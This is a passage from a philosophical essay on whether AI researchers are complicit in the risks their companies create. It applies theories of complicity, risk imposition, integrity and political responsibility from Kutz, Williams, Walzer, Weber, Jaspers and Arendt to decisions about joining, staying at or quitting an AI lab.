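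Kutz's complicity principle rules out this excuse. Under this principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for the harm the group causes, no matter how much difference they make individually. Their participatory intention, the intention to do their part in something the group does together, connects them to the harm.

A participant can be accountable without being as guilty as a lone killer. Levine would not accuse a crewman of homicide, but thinks the crewman has a permanent connection to the dead that someone at home in Iowa does not. Kutz (2000) holds in *Complicitous Accountability* that everyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, and that the response each person owes depends on his position and his relation to the victims.

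Parfit defines the responsible group as the smallest one that could have prevented the harm, so his account has trouble with superfluous contributors. Kutz instead defines the group by what its members intend, so the crew of the thousandth plane belongs to it as much as the crew of the first.

The principle is harder to apply to AI because AI researchers are not trying to kill anyone, whereas the Dresden crews set out to burn a city. But in one of Levine's examples, a person chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people, and Levine counts that as the shareholder's moral problem too. AI researchers intend to help build a more capable model. If building it wrongly endangers people, they take part in that wrong, even though none of them wants the danger.

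The crews also belonged to one force, while AI companies are rivals. A researcher at Anthropic intends to do her part in Anthropic's work and would be glad to see OpenAI fall behind. Kutz's principle makes her accountable for what Anthropic does, but probably not for the race as a whole. The race is more like overfishing, where each boat fishes for itself and together they exhaust the stock. A theory based on shared intentions does little to explain who is responsible for that kind of harm.

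### Whether complicity needs a cause

The main objection is that responsibility without causal influence is empty. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) finds it puzzling that people could be morally tainted by wrongdoing to which they contributed nothing. He argues that accomplices do make a difference, but through the principal, the person who commits the wrong.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, agrees that most cases need no special theory of complicity. Suppose I ask a friend to kill my enemy, thinking there is a 60% chance that he will, and he does. I am as liable as if I had built a machine with a 60% chance of killing my enemy and it had killed him, because in both cases I culpably caused a death.

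Bazargan-Forward thinks a different case does need an account of liability that doesn't depend on causation. A villain collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of criminals donate far more than the job costs. One donor's money is never used, yet he seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that people can be liable for what someone else does at their behest, whether or not they caused it.

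One can also reply, while keeping the causal requirement, that a person can be a cause of something that would have happened without him. Gregory Mellema discusses a dealer who sells an assassin a rifle that other dealers would have sold him. A review of Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* observes that the dealer makes a difference in one sense and not in another. The dealer armed the assassin, even though the assassin would have found another gun. Similarly, a researcher whose code is part of a model helped make that model, even if a substitute would have written similar code.

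Kutz and Gardner can therefore both hold an AI researcher responsible if her work went into a dangerous model. They would disagree about a researcher whose experiments all failed and who influenced nobody, because she took part in the project but it is hard to find anything she caused.

The American case *Attorney General v. Tally* partly supports Kutz's view. Tally's brothers-in-law were hunting a man, and Tally telegraphed an operator to stop a message warning him. The brothers-in-law killed the man. The court held that Tally could be guilty even without proof that the warning would have saved the man, because depriving him of a chance to live was enough. A researcher who speeds up a dangerous project may do something similar by taking away time that others might have used to make it safe.

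### Weighing the contribution

English law treats an accomplice as guilty of the principal's crime, a rule that *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) opposes. Moral judgement can be more finely graded, and *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) offers a way to grade it. A later summary with the same title (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals rather than merely complicit, and each bears full responsibility for it.

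Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- B is the badness of the main wrong.
- R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether he acted voluntarily, knew that he was contributing and knew that it was wrong.
- C is the size of the contribution. It depends on how central the contribution was, how close to the harm, how reversible, and whether the person helped to make the plan.
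- S is how far he shared the wrongdoers' purpose.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his R is zero, so he bears no blame.

The table applies the formula to four people connected with a company that is assumed to be doing wrong by building dangerous AI. The values are invented.

| Person | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who trains new models | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
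| Safety researcher at the same company | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Outside evaluator with inside access | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Academic whose published results the company uses | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

Badness is the same for all four because it measures what the company does. If the company does nothing wrong, nobody is complicit.

They hardly differ in voluntariness either. Reagle gives the example of an engineer who will be fired unless she helps build an oppressive system. Most AI researchers could find other good work, so the threat of dismissal excuses them less, though an employee whose visa depends on the job has a better excuse.

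Knowledge matters most for the academic, who may not know which companies use her results. If she finds out and continues, her R rises to 0.9 and her blame triples to 0.27, although her work is the same. She cannot keep her R low by deliberately not asking, because avoiding the knowledge is also a choice.

The researcher who trains models contributes most directly. If she also helps decide what to train, she may be a co-principal, in which case a formula for accomplices understates her responsibility. Reagle similarly treats consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, while a scientist who develops a better facial recognition algorithm only contributes to later harm. The academic resembles that scientist. Her result may matter more to the company than any one employee's work, but it is further from the harm, and other people decide how to use it.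 However, she cannot take it back once it is public.

Outsiders can limit their contribution by choosing what to publish and how. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, worried that even a harmless reading tool built on a language model would inspire copycats and attract investment, which would speed up AI. He chose to avoid hype and to share such work only if its benefits passed a high bar.

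The evaluator's work comes late, often just before a release, and Lepora and Goodin give late contributions more weight. A favourable report may also help the company sell its model. But the evaluator does not share the company's purpose and may give it a reason to stop. Levine asks whether a reporter embedded with a military unit shares responsibility when the unit kills a civilian. An evaluator's complicity depends largely on his independence, because one who lets the company suppress bad findings is helping it, whatever his intentions.

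The safety researcher is the hardest to judge. Her work makes the model less dangerous, but it can also make it easier to sell, and the company may use the income to train the next one. The 0.3 represents that help, but the formula has no term for the harm she prevents. Lepora and Goodin consider such benefits separately. For them, contributing to a wrong is still wrong in itself, but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Hugo Slim's review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. The safety researcher "has a case to answer", a phrase Slim takes from the book, and a good answer has to identify the harm she prevents.

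The totals are less reliable than the reasons behind them. For example, the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so someone who wholeheartedly joins in a trivial wrong can score higher than someone who reluctantly helps with a terrible one. More than half of the safety researcher's blame score comes from this term, although she may share the company's purpose only in that she wants its AI to be the safe one.

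### The wrong if no catastrophe happens

If the company builds superintelligence and nobody dies, there is no catastrophe for the researchers to be complicit in. Any wrong they did was to impose a risk of death on people who had not agreed to it.

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) starts with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out, so nobody is harmed, but the shooter has plainly violated the victim's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what he did, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him. This suggests that people have a right against being put at risk as well as a right against being harmed. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs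 it.

However, people impose risks on each other all the time. Anyone who uses a toaster creates a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody has a right against their neighbours using toasters.

If the right covered only risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, it would exclude some acts that violate people's rights. Smith describes a shooter who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. If each has six chambers, the risk to the victim is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the shooter still violates the victim's rights. Under a threshold, spreading a risk over more people would also count as an improvement. A man who dumps poison in a pond he shares with one neighbour exposes that neighbour to a risk of 1 in 1,000. If he dumps it in a river instead, a million people each face a risk of 1 in a million.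 The threshold then protects none of them, although he will probably harm someone.

The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that even tiny risks infringe rights but says good enough reasons can justify this. Smith objects that this makes rights very weak, since wanting toast would be enough to override them.

These puzzles matter less for AI development as a whole, because its estimated risk is far higher than a toaster's. A 10% chance of extinction exposes everyone alive to more than half the risk of a round of ordinary Russian roulette. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is almost four times the risk from the poisoned pond.

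In the worked example about a single resignation, staying would expose each person to an extra risk of roughly 1 in 600,000. This is the same risk as in the 100,000 revolvers example, except that the researcher imposes it on everyone in the world. A threshold of 1 in 500,000 for acceptable risk would clear each researcher individually, even if together they imposed a risk thousands of times higher. Kutz's principle avoids this result because it makes each researcher accountable for the risk that the company imposes.

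Smith's own solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If one of the revolvers fires, nothing abnormal has happened, because someone pulled the trigger of a loaded gun. A fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as a hidden fault. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This matters by Smith's standard because if a company lost control of a system it never knew how to control, the loss would need no special explanation. A freak failure of well-tested safeguards would be more like the toaster fire.

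Lack of consent alone cannot distinguish the cases, because neighbours do not consent to the risk from making toast either. Hansson's condition is more helpful: others may expose a person to a risk if this is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic comes close to meeting this condition, since most people both create its risks and benefit from it, under rules that apply to everyone. AI might meet it if its medical benefits reached everybody and the public had a say in how much risk to run. At present a few companies set the level of risk, and nobody guarantees everyone else a share of the gains. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, insists that the rights of the people who impose risks count too. Those rights protect a great deal of ordinary research, but they are a weak defence of endangering everyone.

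### Prohibition, negligence or recklessness

In online arguments about Anthropic, some critics treat building potentially catastrophic AI as simply forbidden, like murder. They say it is no defence that others are doing it too. They argue that if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not join in, even with a method slightly less likely to kill him.

Defenders reply that Bob would live if left alone, whereas humanity may face the same danger even if one company stops. They compare a careful company to a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The critics answer that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. Surgeons do operate without consent on unconscious patients in emergencies, but governments could ask the public for its consent.

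The defenders have a better argument against an absolute rule. A country with nuclear weapons also risks a global catastrophe, and many people who want mutual disarmament would not want their own country to disarm alone. The prohibition also needs a threshold of danger above which nobody may build a machine. A system that its makers expect to kill everyone is clearly above it, but it is less clear whether one with a 0.38% chance of doing so is.

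Another view is that most employees are guilty of something closer to negligence, because they do not believe their work will do such harm and have not examined the arguments carefully enough. That may be fair to someone who has barely thought about the risk. But lawyers distinguish negligence, failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, from recklessness, knowingly taking an unjustified risk. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that there was around a 25% chance that doing so was a horrible mistake. Someone who gives such an estimate has noticed the risk, so the relevant charge is recklessness. The employee's defense was that the work reduces the risk of extinction on balance. That belief may justify the work if it is well founded, but otherwise a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm would be very hard to defend.

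### Users, investors and taxpayers

If small contributions to a shared risk make people complicit, almost everyone may be complicit. Levine raises this problem using the example of drivers on the Washington Beltway, who nearly all speed and together cause at least one death a day. The average driver doesn't make the road more dangerous by keeping up with traffic, and would make it slightly more dangerous by slowing down.

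Users of AI are in a similar position. Their subscriptions help pay for the next model, but someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter is not trying to help build superintelligence. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, most users contribute very little and do not share the company's purpose. A large customer who pays a company to build a more powerful model bears more responsibility.

Investors are closer to employees, because they provide money for the company to grow. If the company raises more than it spends, an investor whose money sits in the bank has a poor excuse, for the same reason as the donor whose money the assassin never used. The comparison is imperfect, since the donors wanted a murder and the investors want a profit. People who buy shares from other shareholders give the company no new money, but they still choose to own part of it.

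Taxpayers have the best excuse because, if a government funds AI companies, the law compels them to pay. Their contribution is no more voluntary than the bank teller's. They choose how to vote, but that raises a question about their responsibility as citizens, which does not depend on complicity.

### What quitting leaves behind

When a researcher quits, the company keeps her code, and her colleagues keep what she taught them. Reagle considers a robber who helps plan a heist and then backs out. The robber is still a co-principal in the conspiracy and a complicit contributor to the robbery, though not a co-principal in it. A researcher who designed a training method and then resigned is in much the same position when the company uses it.

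An accomplice can sometimes escape criminal liability for past help, but not just by walking away. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, an accomplice must withdraw before the crime and also either deprive his help of all effect, warn the police in time or otherwise make a proper effort to prevent the crime. Researchers can rarely deprive their help of all effect, because a company can keep using the techniques they gave it, but they can warn people and try to prevent the harm. If the law is a good guide to morality here, someone who made an important contribution and now thinks it was wrong has a duty to at least make a serious attempt at one of these.

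How much she owes depends on what she contributed and what she knew. A person who wrote routine code before she understood the danger owes less than one who led a major training run while believing it might end in disaster. Levine thinks the Dresden crews owed regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. None of that could undo the bombing, but a crewman who said he didn't care because he had made no difference would have shown a moral defect.

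According to the review of Mellema's book, someone who covers up a finished wrong contributes to a new wrong, such as the wrongdoer's escape from justice, rather than to the original one. So a former employee who keeps quiet about a safety failure may become complicit in the company's concealment, but her silence does not make her more responsible for the models she trained. If she keeps her shares, she also remains an investor.

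A person who quits an AI company no longer takes part in its work, but she may still owe something for the work she has already done. The risk to everyone else also remains unless her refusal changes what the company or its rivals do. Someone who never joined has no past work to make amends for, so if that person also owes political work to change the race, the reason must be something other than complicity in building AI.

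## Conscience, integrity and clean hands

A person who has never helped build advanced AI may think she owes nothing more. The essayist Henry David Thoreau gave the classic defence of this view in *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849), which he wrote to oppose slavery and the American war on Mexico.

### Thoreau's minimal duty

Thoreau held that a man has no duty to devote himself to ending even an enormous wrong, because he may properly have other concerns, but that he does have a duty to "wash his hands of it" and give it no practical support. In Thoreau's image, a man who follows his own pursuits while sitting on someone else's shoulders may continue them, but he must get off first.

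The duty requires little, but it holds however much a person loses by fulfilling it. Thoreau writes that someone who has unjustly taken a plank from a drowning man must give it back, even if they drown as a result. He also criticises people who refuse only in part. His neighbours said they would never march to Mexico, yet they paid the taxes that sent others in their place. Similarly, a researcher who refuses to train models herself but invests in an AI company is paying others to train them.

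Thoreau's rule has a lot in its favour. A duty to end every wrong in the world would take over anyone's life. A biologist who turns down an AI company to study malaria does not seem to have failed anyone by not campaigning about AI as well. She can also refuse on her own, whereas a new law depends on many other people, and it would be unfair to blame her if they voted against it. And if everyone able to build advanced AI followed the rule, nobody would build it, so the blame for the remaining danger falls on those who break it. However, knowing who is to blame does not tell her what to do when she can see that others will break the rule.

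Thoreau wanted to keep his hands clean, but he also argued that refusal would work. He claimed that if one honest man in Massachusetts withdrew his support from the government and went to jail for it, slavery in America would end. His own experience suggests otherwise. The authorities jailed him after he had gone six years without paying his poll tax, then released him after one night because somebody else paid it. The state still got its money, much as an AI company hires someone else when one person refuses a job. It took a civil war to end slavery, sixteen years after the essay appeared.

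Thoreau's argument for mass refusal is more convincing. He thought a state that had to choose between jailing all its just men and giving up slavery would give up slavery, and he told officials who asked him what to do that they should resign. But this argument depends on results, and it does not show that one person's refusal is enough when few others join in. Hannah Arendt later objected that Thoreau's rule suits a private conscience better than a citizen.

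### George and the weapons laboratory

The English philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts only by their effects on everyone's welfare.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to a rival without such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly to keep the rival out.

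Williams thinks a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept. He traces this to the idea of negative responsibility, that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra research his rival does.

Williams objects that this destroys George's integrity. By integrity he means acting from the projects and convictions with which a person most closely identifies, such as a cause he has built his life around, rather than honesty or a spotless record. A utilitarian can count George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, but George must then drop it if the total favors taking the job. It does so here only because another chemist is keen on weapons research. George would have to set aside his deepest convictions because of someone else's ambitions,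 and Williams considers this demand absurd.

Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but not that integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He objects that utilitarians reach this answer too easily, without considering the difference between killing someone and having someone else kill because of what one does.

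### Consequentialist replies

The bluntest reply is that the people whom the weapons kill gain nothing from George's integrity. If the rival's zeal would lead to thousands of extra deaths, it is hard to believe that George may refuse the job. Williams's judgement about Jim suggests that he would agree once the number of deaths was high enough, though he gives no rule for how high.

Consequentialists who want to agree with Williams can point to less direct effects. The job might make George miserable, or his example might encourage other people to take worse jobs. Williams replies that if taking the job is right, a utilitarian must regard George's guilt about it as irrational, and can hardly give it much weight. He adds that George is not prominent enough for many people to follow his example.

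According to Williams, critics who would call George squeamish assume what they need to prove. George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he does not experience it as a discomfort that he could put up with for a good cause. A critic has to show that the belief is false.

A harder question for Williams is what George is committed to. If George wants to rid the world of chemical and biological weapons, he might serve that aim better by taking the job and working slowly. His commitment requires him to refuse only if it includes not making such weapons himself. Williams raises a similar question about Jim when he asks how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed.

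Integrity can also support bad projects. A researcher who has built his life around creating superintelligence could complain that a ban would force him to abandon what he cares about most. George's refusal seems admirable partly because most readers share his opposition to biological weapons. His integrity explains why he cannot treat that conviction as one preference among others, but it does not show that the conviction is right.

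### From George to an AI researcher

| | George | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the job | Poor health, small children, few offers | Usually has other good offers |
| Number of posts | One | Thousands, at several companies |
| Replacement | A known rival who is likely to be keener | Unknown, perhaps less careful |
| Aim of the work | Weapons | More capable models, with a risk of catastrophe |
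| People at risk | Possible targets of the weapons | Everyone, including the researcher |
| Other options | None in the story | Speaking out, organising colleagues, campaigning |

George and the researcher both face the replaceability argument, that someone else will do the work if they refuse. George has the better excuse for taking the job, because his family needs the money. If he may still refuse, so may a researcher who could easily find other work, unless the researcher would do more good by taking the job than George would.

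The keener rival matters less when there are thousands of jobs. Suppose the rival would do twice as much work as George. In a laboratory of ten chemists where the other nine work at George's pace, hiring the rival instead of George raises output by 10%. In an AI company with 2,000 researchers, the same swap raises it by 0.05%. Because there are so many of them, AI researchers can also refuse together, which George cannot do.

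The larger stakes make small differences important again. If a researcher knew that taking the job would lower the chance of catastrophe by even 1 in 600,000, saving about 13,000 lives in expectation, her wish to have no part in the work would be a poor reason to refuse. But she can't know this, and she might instead raise the risk by the same amount by speeding up the race.

This uncertainty makes her position different from the cases Williams discusses. His later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* considers only what he calls reliable choices, where it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to something worse. He adds that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result must be to justify it. An AI researcher rarely faces a reliable choice, which weakens the case for joining. But Williams also warns against assuming that such choices never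 arise, and a few people may have good evidence that a particular safety job would go to someone careless if they turned it down.

Unlike George, who can only take the job or turn it down, the researcher can also speak out. Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily cut off other courses of action. A researcher can warn the public or press for a law, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the mathematician Norbert Wiener did in their own field after they refused weapons work. Her integrity may even require her to speak out, since someone whose deepest conviction is that AI could kill everyone would hardly be acting on it if she resigned and never raised the subject again.

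### Dissociation without results

A refusal might have value even if it doesn't affect AI development. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, by the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991), considers people who protest against a serious injustice with no reasonable hope of ending it, preventing another or touching anyone's conscience. Some observers admire them, especially if they take a risk. Others think such protest is foolish and suspect the protesters of wanting to be, or at least to look, morally pure. Hill argues that protest can have value as a way of dissociating oneself from a wrong.

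Suppose a club expels a man because of his race, and one member resigns in protest. If she had stayed and kept quiet, the club would have continued to act in her name too, and the man could reasonably have counted her among the people who wronged him. By resigning, she makes it clear to him that she is not one of them, which matters to their relationship even though he is still expelled.

A researcher can dissociate herself from an AI company in the same way, but only if she meets three conditions. She needs some tie to break, so an employee can do it more fully than someone whom the company never tried to recruit. The break also has to be real. If she resigns in protest but keeps her shares, she still stands to profit from the work she condemns. Finally, other people must be able to tell her protest from an ordinary change of job. A researcher who leaves silently may have a clear conscience,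 but she has told nobody that the company is putting them at risk.

Hill's question is also limited to protest that has no reasonable hope of success. Someone who could do more has less reason to settle for a gesture. If a researcher knows that her company hid a failed safety test, and she could report it to a regulator at little risk to herself, resigning with a letter about her conscience is a poor way to oppose the wrong. Dissociation is a good reason to refuse, but it does not excuse her from acting effectively when she can.

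### Weber's two ethics

An objection to refusing may show that a researcher should take the job, or only that she should do more after turning it down. The German sociologist Max Weber made an objection in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, published in 1919, that people often use to argue for the first conclusion, although it supports the second much better.

Weber says that all ethical conduct can follow one of two opposed maxims. A person who follows the ethic of conviction, which a standard English translation calls the ethic of ultimate ends, does what is right and leaves the results to God. A person who follows the ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of his actions. Weber does not equate the ethic of conviction with irresponsibility, or the ethic of responsibility with opportunism.

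People who follow Weber's ethic of conviction and those who follow his ethic of responsibility differ in how they treat other people's failings. Weber describes a revolutionary trade unionist whose actions strengthen the enemies of his class. If he follows the ethic of conviction, pointing this out to him is useless, because he will blame the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility expects people to have ordinary faults and takes the blame for results he could have foreseen.

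Weber also discusses the rich young man in the Gospels, who is told to give away everything he has. The command applies to him whatever anyone else does. A politician would object that this makes no sense unless everyone has to do it, and would propose a tax. A researcher who gives up an AI job is like a rich man who obeys the command. A law that slows every company is like the tax, and it would do far more to slow the race than the researcher's refusal.

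But a rich man can give away his money and also vote for the tax. A researcher can likewise refuse to build AI and also campaign for the law, so the example is no reason to take the job. The ethic of responsibility can even be a reason to turn it down, because a researcher who allows for ordinary human faults may foresee that managers under pressure from rivals will ignore her advice, and that her work will mainly help them go faster. Weber's criticism applies to a researcher who refuses and then blames others for whatever happens.

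Weber did not want people to live by the ethic of responsibility alone. He suspected that nine out of ten of the self-declared idealists around him were windbags, but he found it immensely moving when a mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences reaches a point where he says, in Luther's words, "Here I stand; I can do no other." To that extent, Weber says, the two ethics are "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements", and only someone who unites them can have a calling for politics. They can still require opposite choices in the same situation. Weber thinks no one can prescribe when to follow which, so his lecture gives a researcher no rule for deciding whether she has reached the point where she can do no other.

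He was also describing what politics demands of those who take it up. He thought people who could not bear its disappointments would do better to be good to those around them and get on with their daily work. That is close to Thoreau's view, and it leaves open whether an AI researcher has any duty to enter politics.

### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Critics sometimes accuse refusers of caring more about their own virtue than about the people in danger. Williams replies that this is a separate criticism only if the critic identifies a particular motive. Otherwise the critic is just repeating that the person did not do what a utilitarian would recommend.

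The motive Williams has in mind is a concern with oneself in place of a concern for others. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts out of great love for Isolde with one who acts to protect his image of himself as a great Tristan.

Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams describes a man who neglects a dependent because he likes to see himself as a servant of the general good. A safety researcher who stays at an AI company because she enjoys thinking of herself as the person who will save humanity is as self-indulgent as one who resigns because she enjoys thinking of herself as conscientious.

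Williams argues that integrity is not a motive, in reply to the worry that concern for one's integrity can seem self-regarding by definition. People show integrity when they act on what they care about most deeply, which is usually not themselves. He says much the same about the thought that, even if others do evil, "not through me", which expresses no motive of its own. One person may say it from fear of being tainted, which can be a kind of cowardice, and another may simply believe that the act is wrong.

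These motives are hard to tell apart, even in oneself. Williams treats a willingness to make a sacrifice as some evidence of sincerity, although people can also admire themselves while making it. An employee who gives up valuable shares by resigning is harder to accuse of self-indulgence than one who waits until she has sold them, but she could still be suspected of it.

The accusation that a researcher turned down a job mainly to protect her own record is a criticism of her motive. Even if it is true, it does not show that she should have taken the job, because a vain person can still make the right decision. The accusation is more serious if she then loses interest in the danger. If she refused out of fear for other people, one would expect her to help them when she easily can. If she does nothing, she may have been worried mainly about her own record.

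### Walzer and dirty hands

Williams treated politicians as a separate problem, because citizens and supporters rely on them to get results that can require wrongful acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces this problem to Machiavelli and credits the American political theorist Michael Walzer with most of its present popularity.

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In his other main example, a leader who has always condemned torture comes to power during a colonial war. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows the location of bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. Walzer thinks such an act can be exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms and still leave the politician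 guilty of a wrong. In his view, a good politician is willing to do it, but knows he is guilty and does not pretend otherwise.

This seems to support the safety researcher who joins a company she thinks is doing wrong. But if Walzer is right, she can't also claim that her good reasons keep her hands clean. He imagines a man who believes an execution is wrong but joins the firing squad for some overriding reason. Some of the rifles contain blanks, so nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. Walzer says if this comforts the man, his objection to the execution was not serious. A researcher who thinks her company is endangering the world should likewise take little comfort from being one of 2,000 people, none of whom knows whose work was decisive.

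Walzer says politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. He compares this to the legal right not to incriminate oneself, and says good people will be in no hurry to give it up, although they sometimes have reason to. So the problem of dirty hands does not normally count against a researcher who declines to join an AI company.

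The objection that refusing only keeps one's own hands clean counts more against some people who quit than against people who never joined. Walzer regards a political candidate's decision to run as a commitment to do whatever is necessary, within rational limits, to win. A researcher who accepts responsibility for a company's safety work has also made a commitment, and other people may be relying on her to block a dangerous release. She is less free to leave just before the company decides on a release than she was to turn down the job.

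Walzer observes that politicians take chances for the public's good that put some of the public in danger. Politicians at least claim to act in the public's name, and in a democracy voters can remove them. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies. They may be tempted to make the politician's excuse that someone has to make the hard choices, but they would still have to explain why they should be the ones to make them.

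Researchers who go into politics after refusing to build AI may not be able to keep their hands clean there either. Suppose the only AI safety bill that could pass would limit the training of new models but protect companies from lawsuits over harm their existing models have already done. A campaigner who supports it helps deny the victims compensation, but if she opposes it, the race may go on without limits. Under Thoreau's rule, she should have nothing to do with the bill, but she may do more good by supporting it and admitting that she has let the victims down.

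## Political responsibility without personal guilt

A person who has done nothing wrong can still have political responsibility, because people bear it as members of a community or as participants in a social process. In 1952, for example, West Germany agreed to pay compensation to Israel and Jewish survivors of the Holocaust. A German born in 1950 later helped fund such payments through his taxes, although he was not guilty of the crimes. If responsibility for the AI race works similarly, a researcher who has never trained a model may still have a duty to do political work.

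### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The Nazis forced the philosopher Karl Jaspers out of his professorship at Heidelberg in 1937. Soon after the regime fell, he gave lectures on whether the Germans were guilty as a people. In the resulting book, *The Question of German Guilt* (1947), he separates four kinds of guilt, each with its own judge.

| Kind of guilt | What it consists of | Who judges it |
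|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking a clear law | A court |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that does wrong | Whoever has power over the state, such as the victors in a war |
| Moral | One's own acts and failures to act | One's own conscience, with the help of friends |
| Metaphysical | Staying alive while others were murdered, instead of dying in protest | God |

Political guilt extends even to people who opposed the wrong. A German who had always voted against Hitler still had to help pay reparations, because he was a citizen of the state that owed them. This is closer to sharing a debt than to ordinary guilt. Jaspers denied that a whole people could be morally guilty. According to Mostly About Stories' *Karl Jaspers on War Guilt*, he thought people begin to hate when they hold a group guilty of anything beyond its political failures.

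In the AI race, a manager who illegally hides a failed safety test from a regulator would be criminally guilty. A researcher who trains a model she thinks it is reckless to build would have to answer to her conscience. If a government recklessly subsidised the race, its citizens, including those who had refused to work on AI, would be politically responsible for that.

### Arendt on membership

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had studied under Jaspers and fled Germany in 1933, thought it was a mistake to use the word "guilt" in political cases. In her posthumous essay *Collective Responsibility* (1987), she argues that guilt is strictly personal because it refers to something a particular person did. Many innocent Germans declared after the war that they were all guilty. She writes that "where all are guilty, nobody is", so these declarations sounded noble but helped the real culprits.

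Unlike guilt, responsibility can extend to things a person did not do. Arendt calls this responsibility collective when the person bears it because she belongs to a group and no voluntary act of hers can dissolve that membership. A business partnership does not count, because a partner can leave it at will.

These conditions exclude some cases that look collective. If a thousand good swimmers on a beach let a man drown, they are not collectively responsible in Arendt's sense, because they were only a crowd. Bank robbers do form a group, but each is guilty to some degree of what he did himself, so none of them is answering for other people's acts.

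A job at an AI company, like a business partnership, is something a person can choose to leave. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI stops being an employee, but if she is American, she remains one. Arendt points out that emigrating would only exchange one community's responsibilities for another's. Quitting therefore ends the employment that made the researcher complicit in the company's work, but it doesn't change her responsibility as a citizen.

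On Arendt's account, Americans are answerable for what their government does about an American company such as OpenAI, including leaving it free to race, buying its models for the military or turning down an agreement with China. They are not answerable for everything the company does, because it does not act in the name of the United States. They have something to answer for only if the government's decisions are wrong.

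Arendt's second condition is harder to apply to the AI race. A farmer in Kenya would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, but he doesn't belong to any of the states that could prevent it. Americans and Chinese belong to such states, but they have no common government that could make both countries slow down. Humanity is therefore more like the swimmers on the beach than like a nation. Arendt can explain why Americans are responsible for American policy, but not why they should care about what happens to the Kenyan farmer. They need an ordinary moral reason for that, such as his right not to have strangers put him at risk.

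### Concern for the world

In *Collective Responsibility*, Arendt also distinguishes morality from politics. For her, moral questions about conduct centre on the self and whether a person could live with herself after doing something, while political questions centre on what will happen to the world she shares with others.

A researcher who turns down a job training new models has answered the moral question, because she can live with herself. But the political question remains open, because the company is still training the models and may already have hired someone else.

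Arendt used this distinction against Thoreau in her essay *Civil Disobedience* (1970). Thoreau counseled people to wash their hands of a wrong, and she called such counsels of conscience unpolitical. According to Common Dreams' *Change the World, Not Yourself, or How Arendt Called Out Thoreau* (2018), she would agree that it is better to abstain from injustice than to take part in it. But she worried that people who follow Thoreau may become complacent about any evil in which they are not personally complicit.

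Arendt saw civil disobedience as something citizens do together. Berkowitz (2026), in *Our Concern With Ourselves*, describes it as an organised movement of a substantial minority that breaks the law over a public wrong. Quitting a job breaks no law, so even a mass resignation of researchers would not be civil disobedience. But a group that stopped work together and demanded a law would be acting politically in Arendt's sense, unlike an employee who left quietly because the work troubled her.

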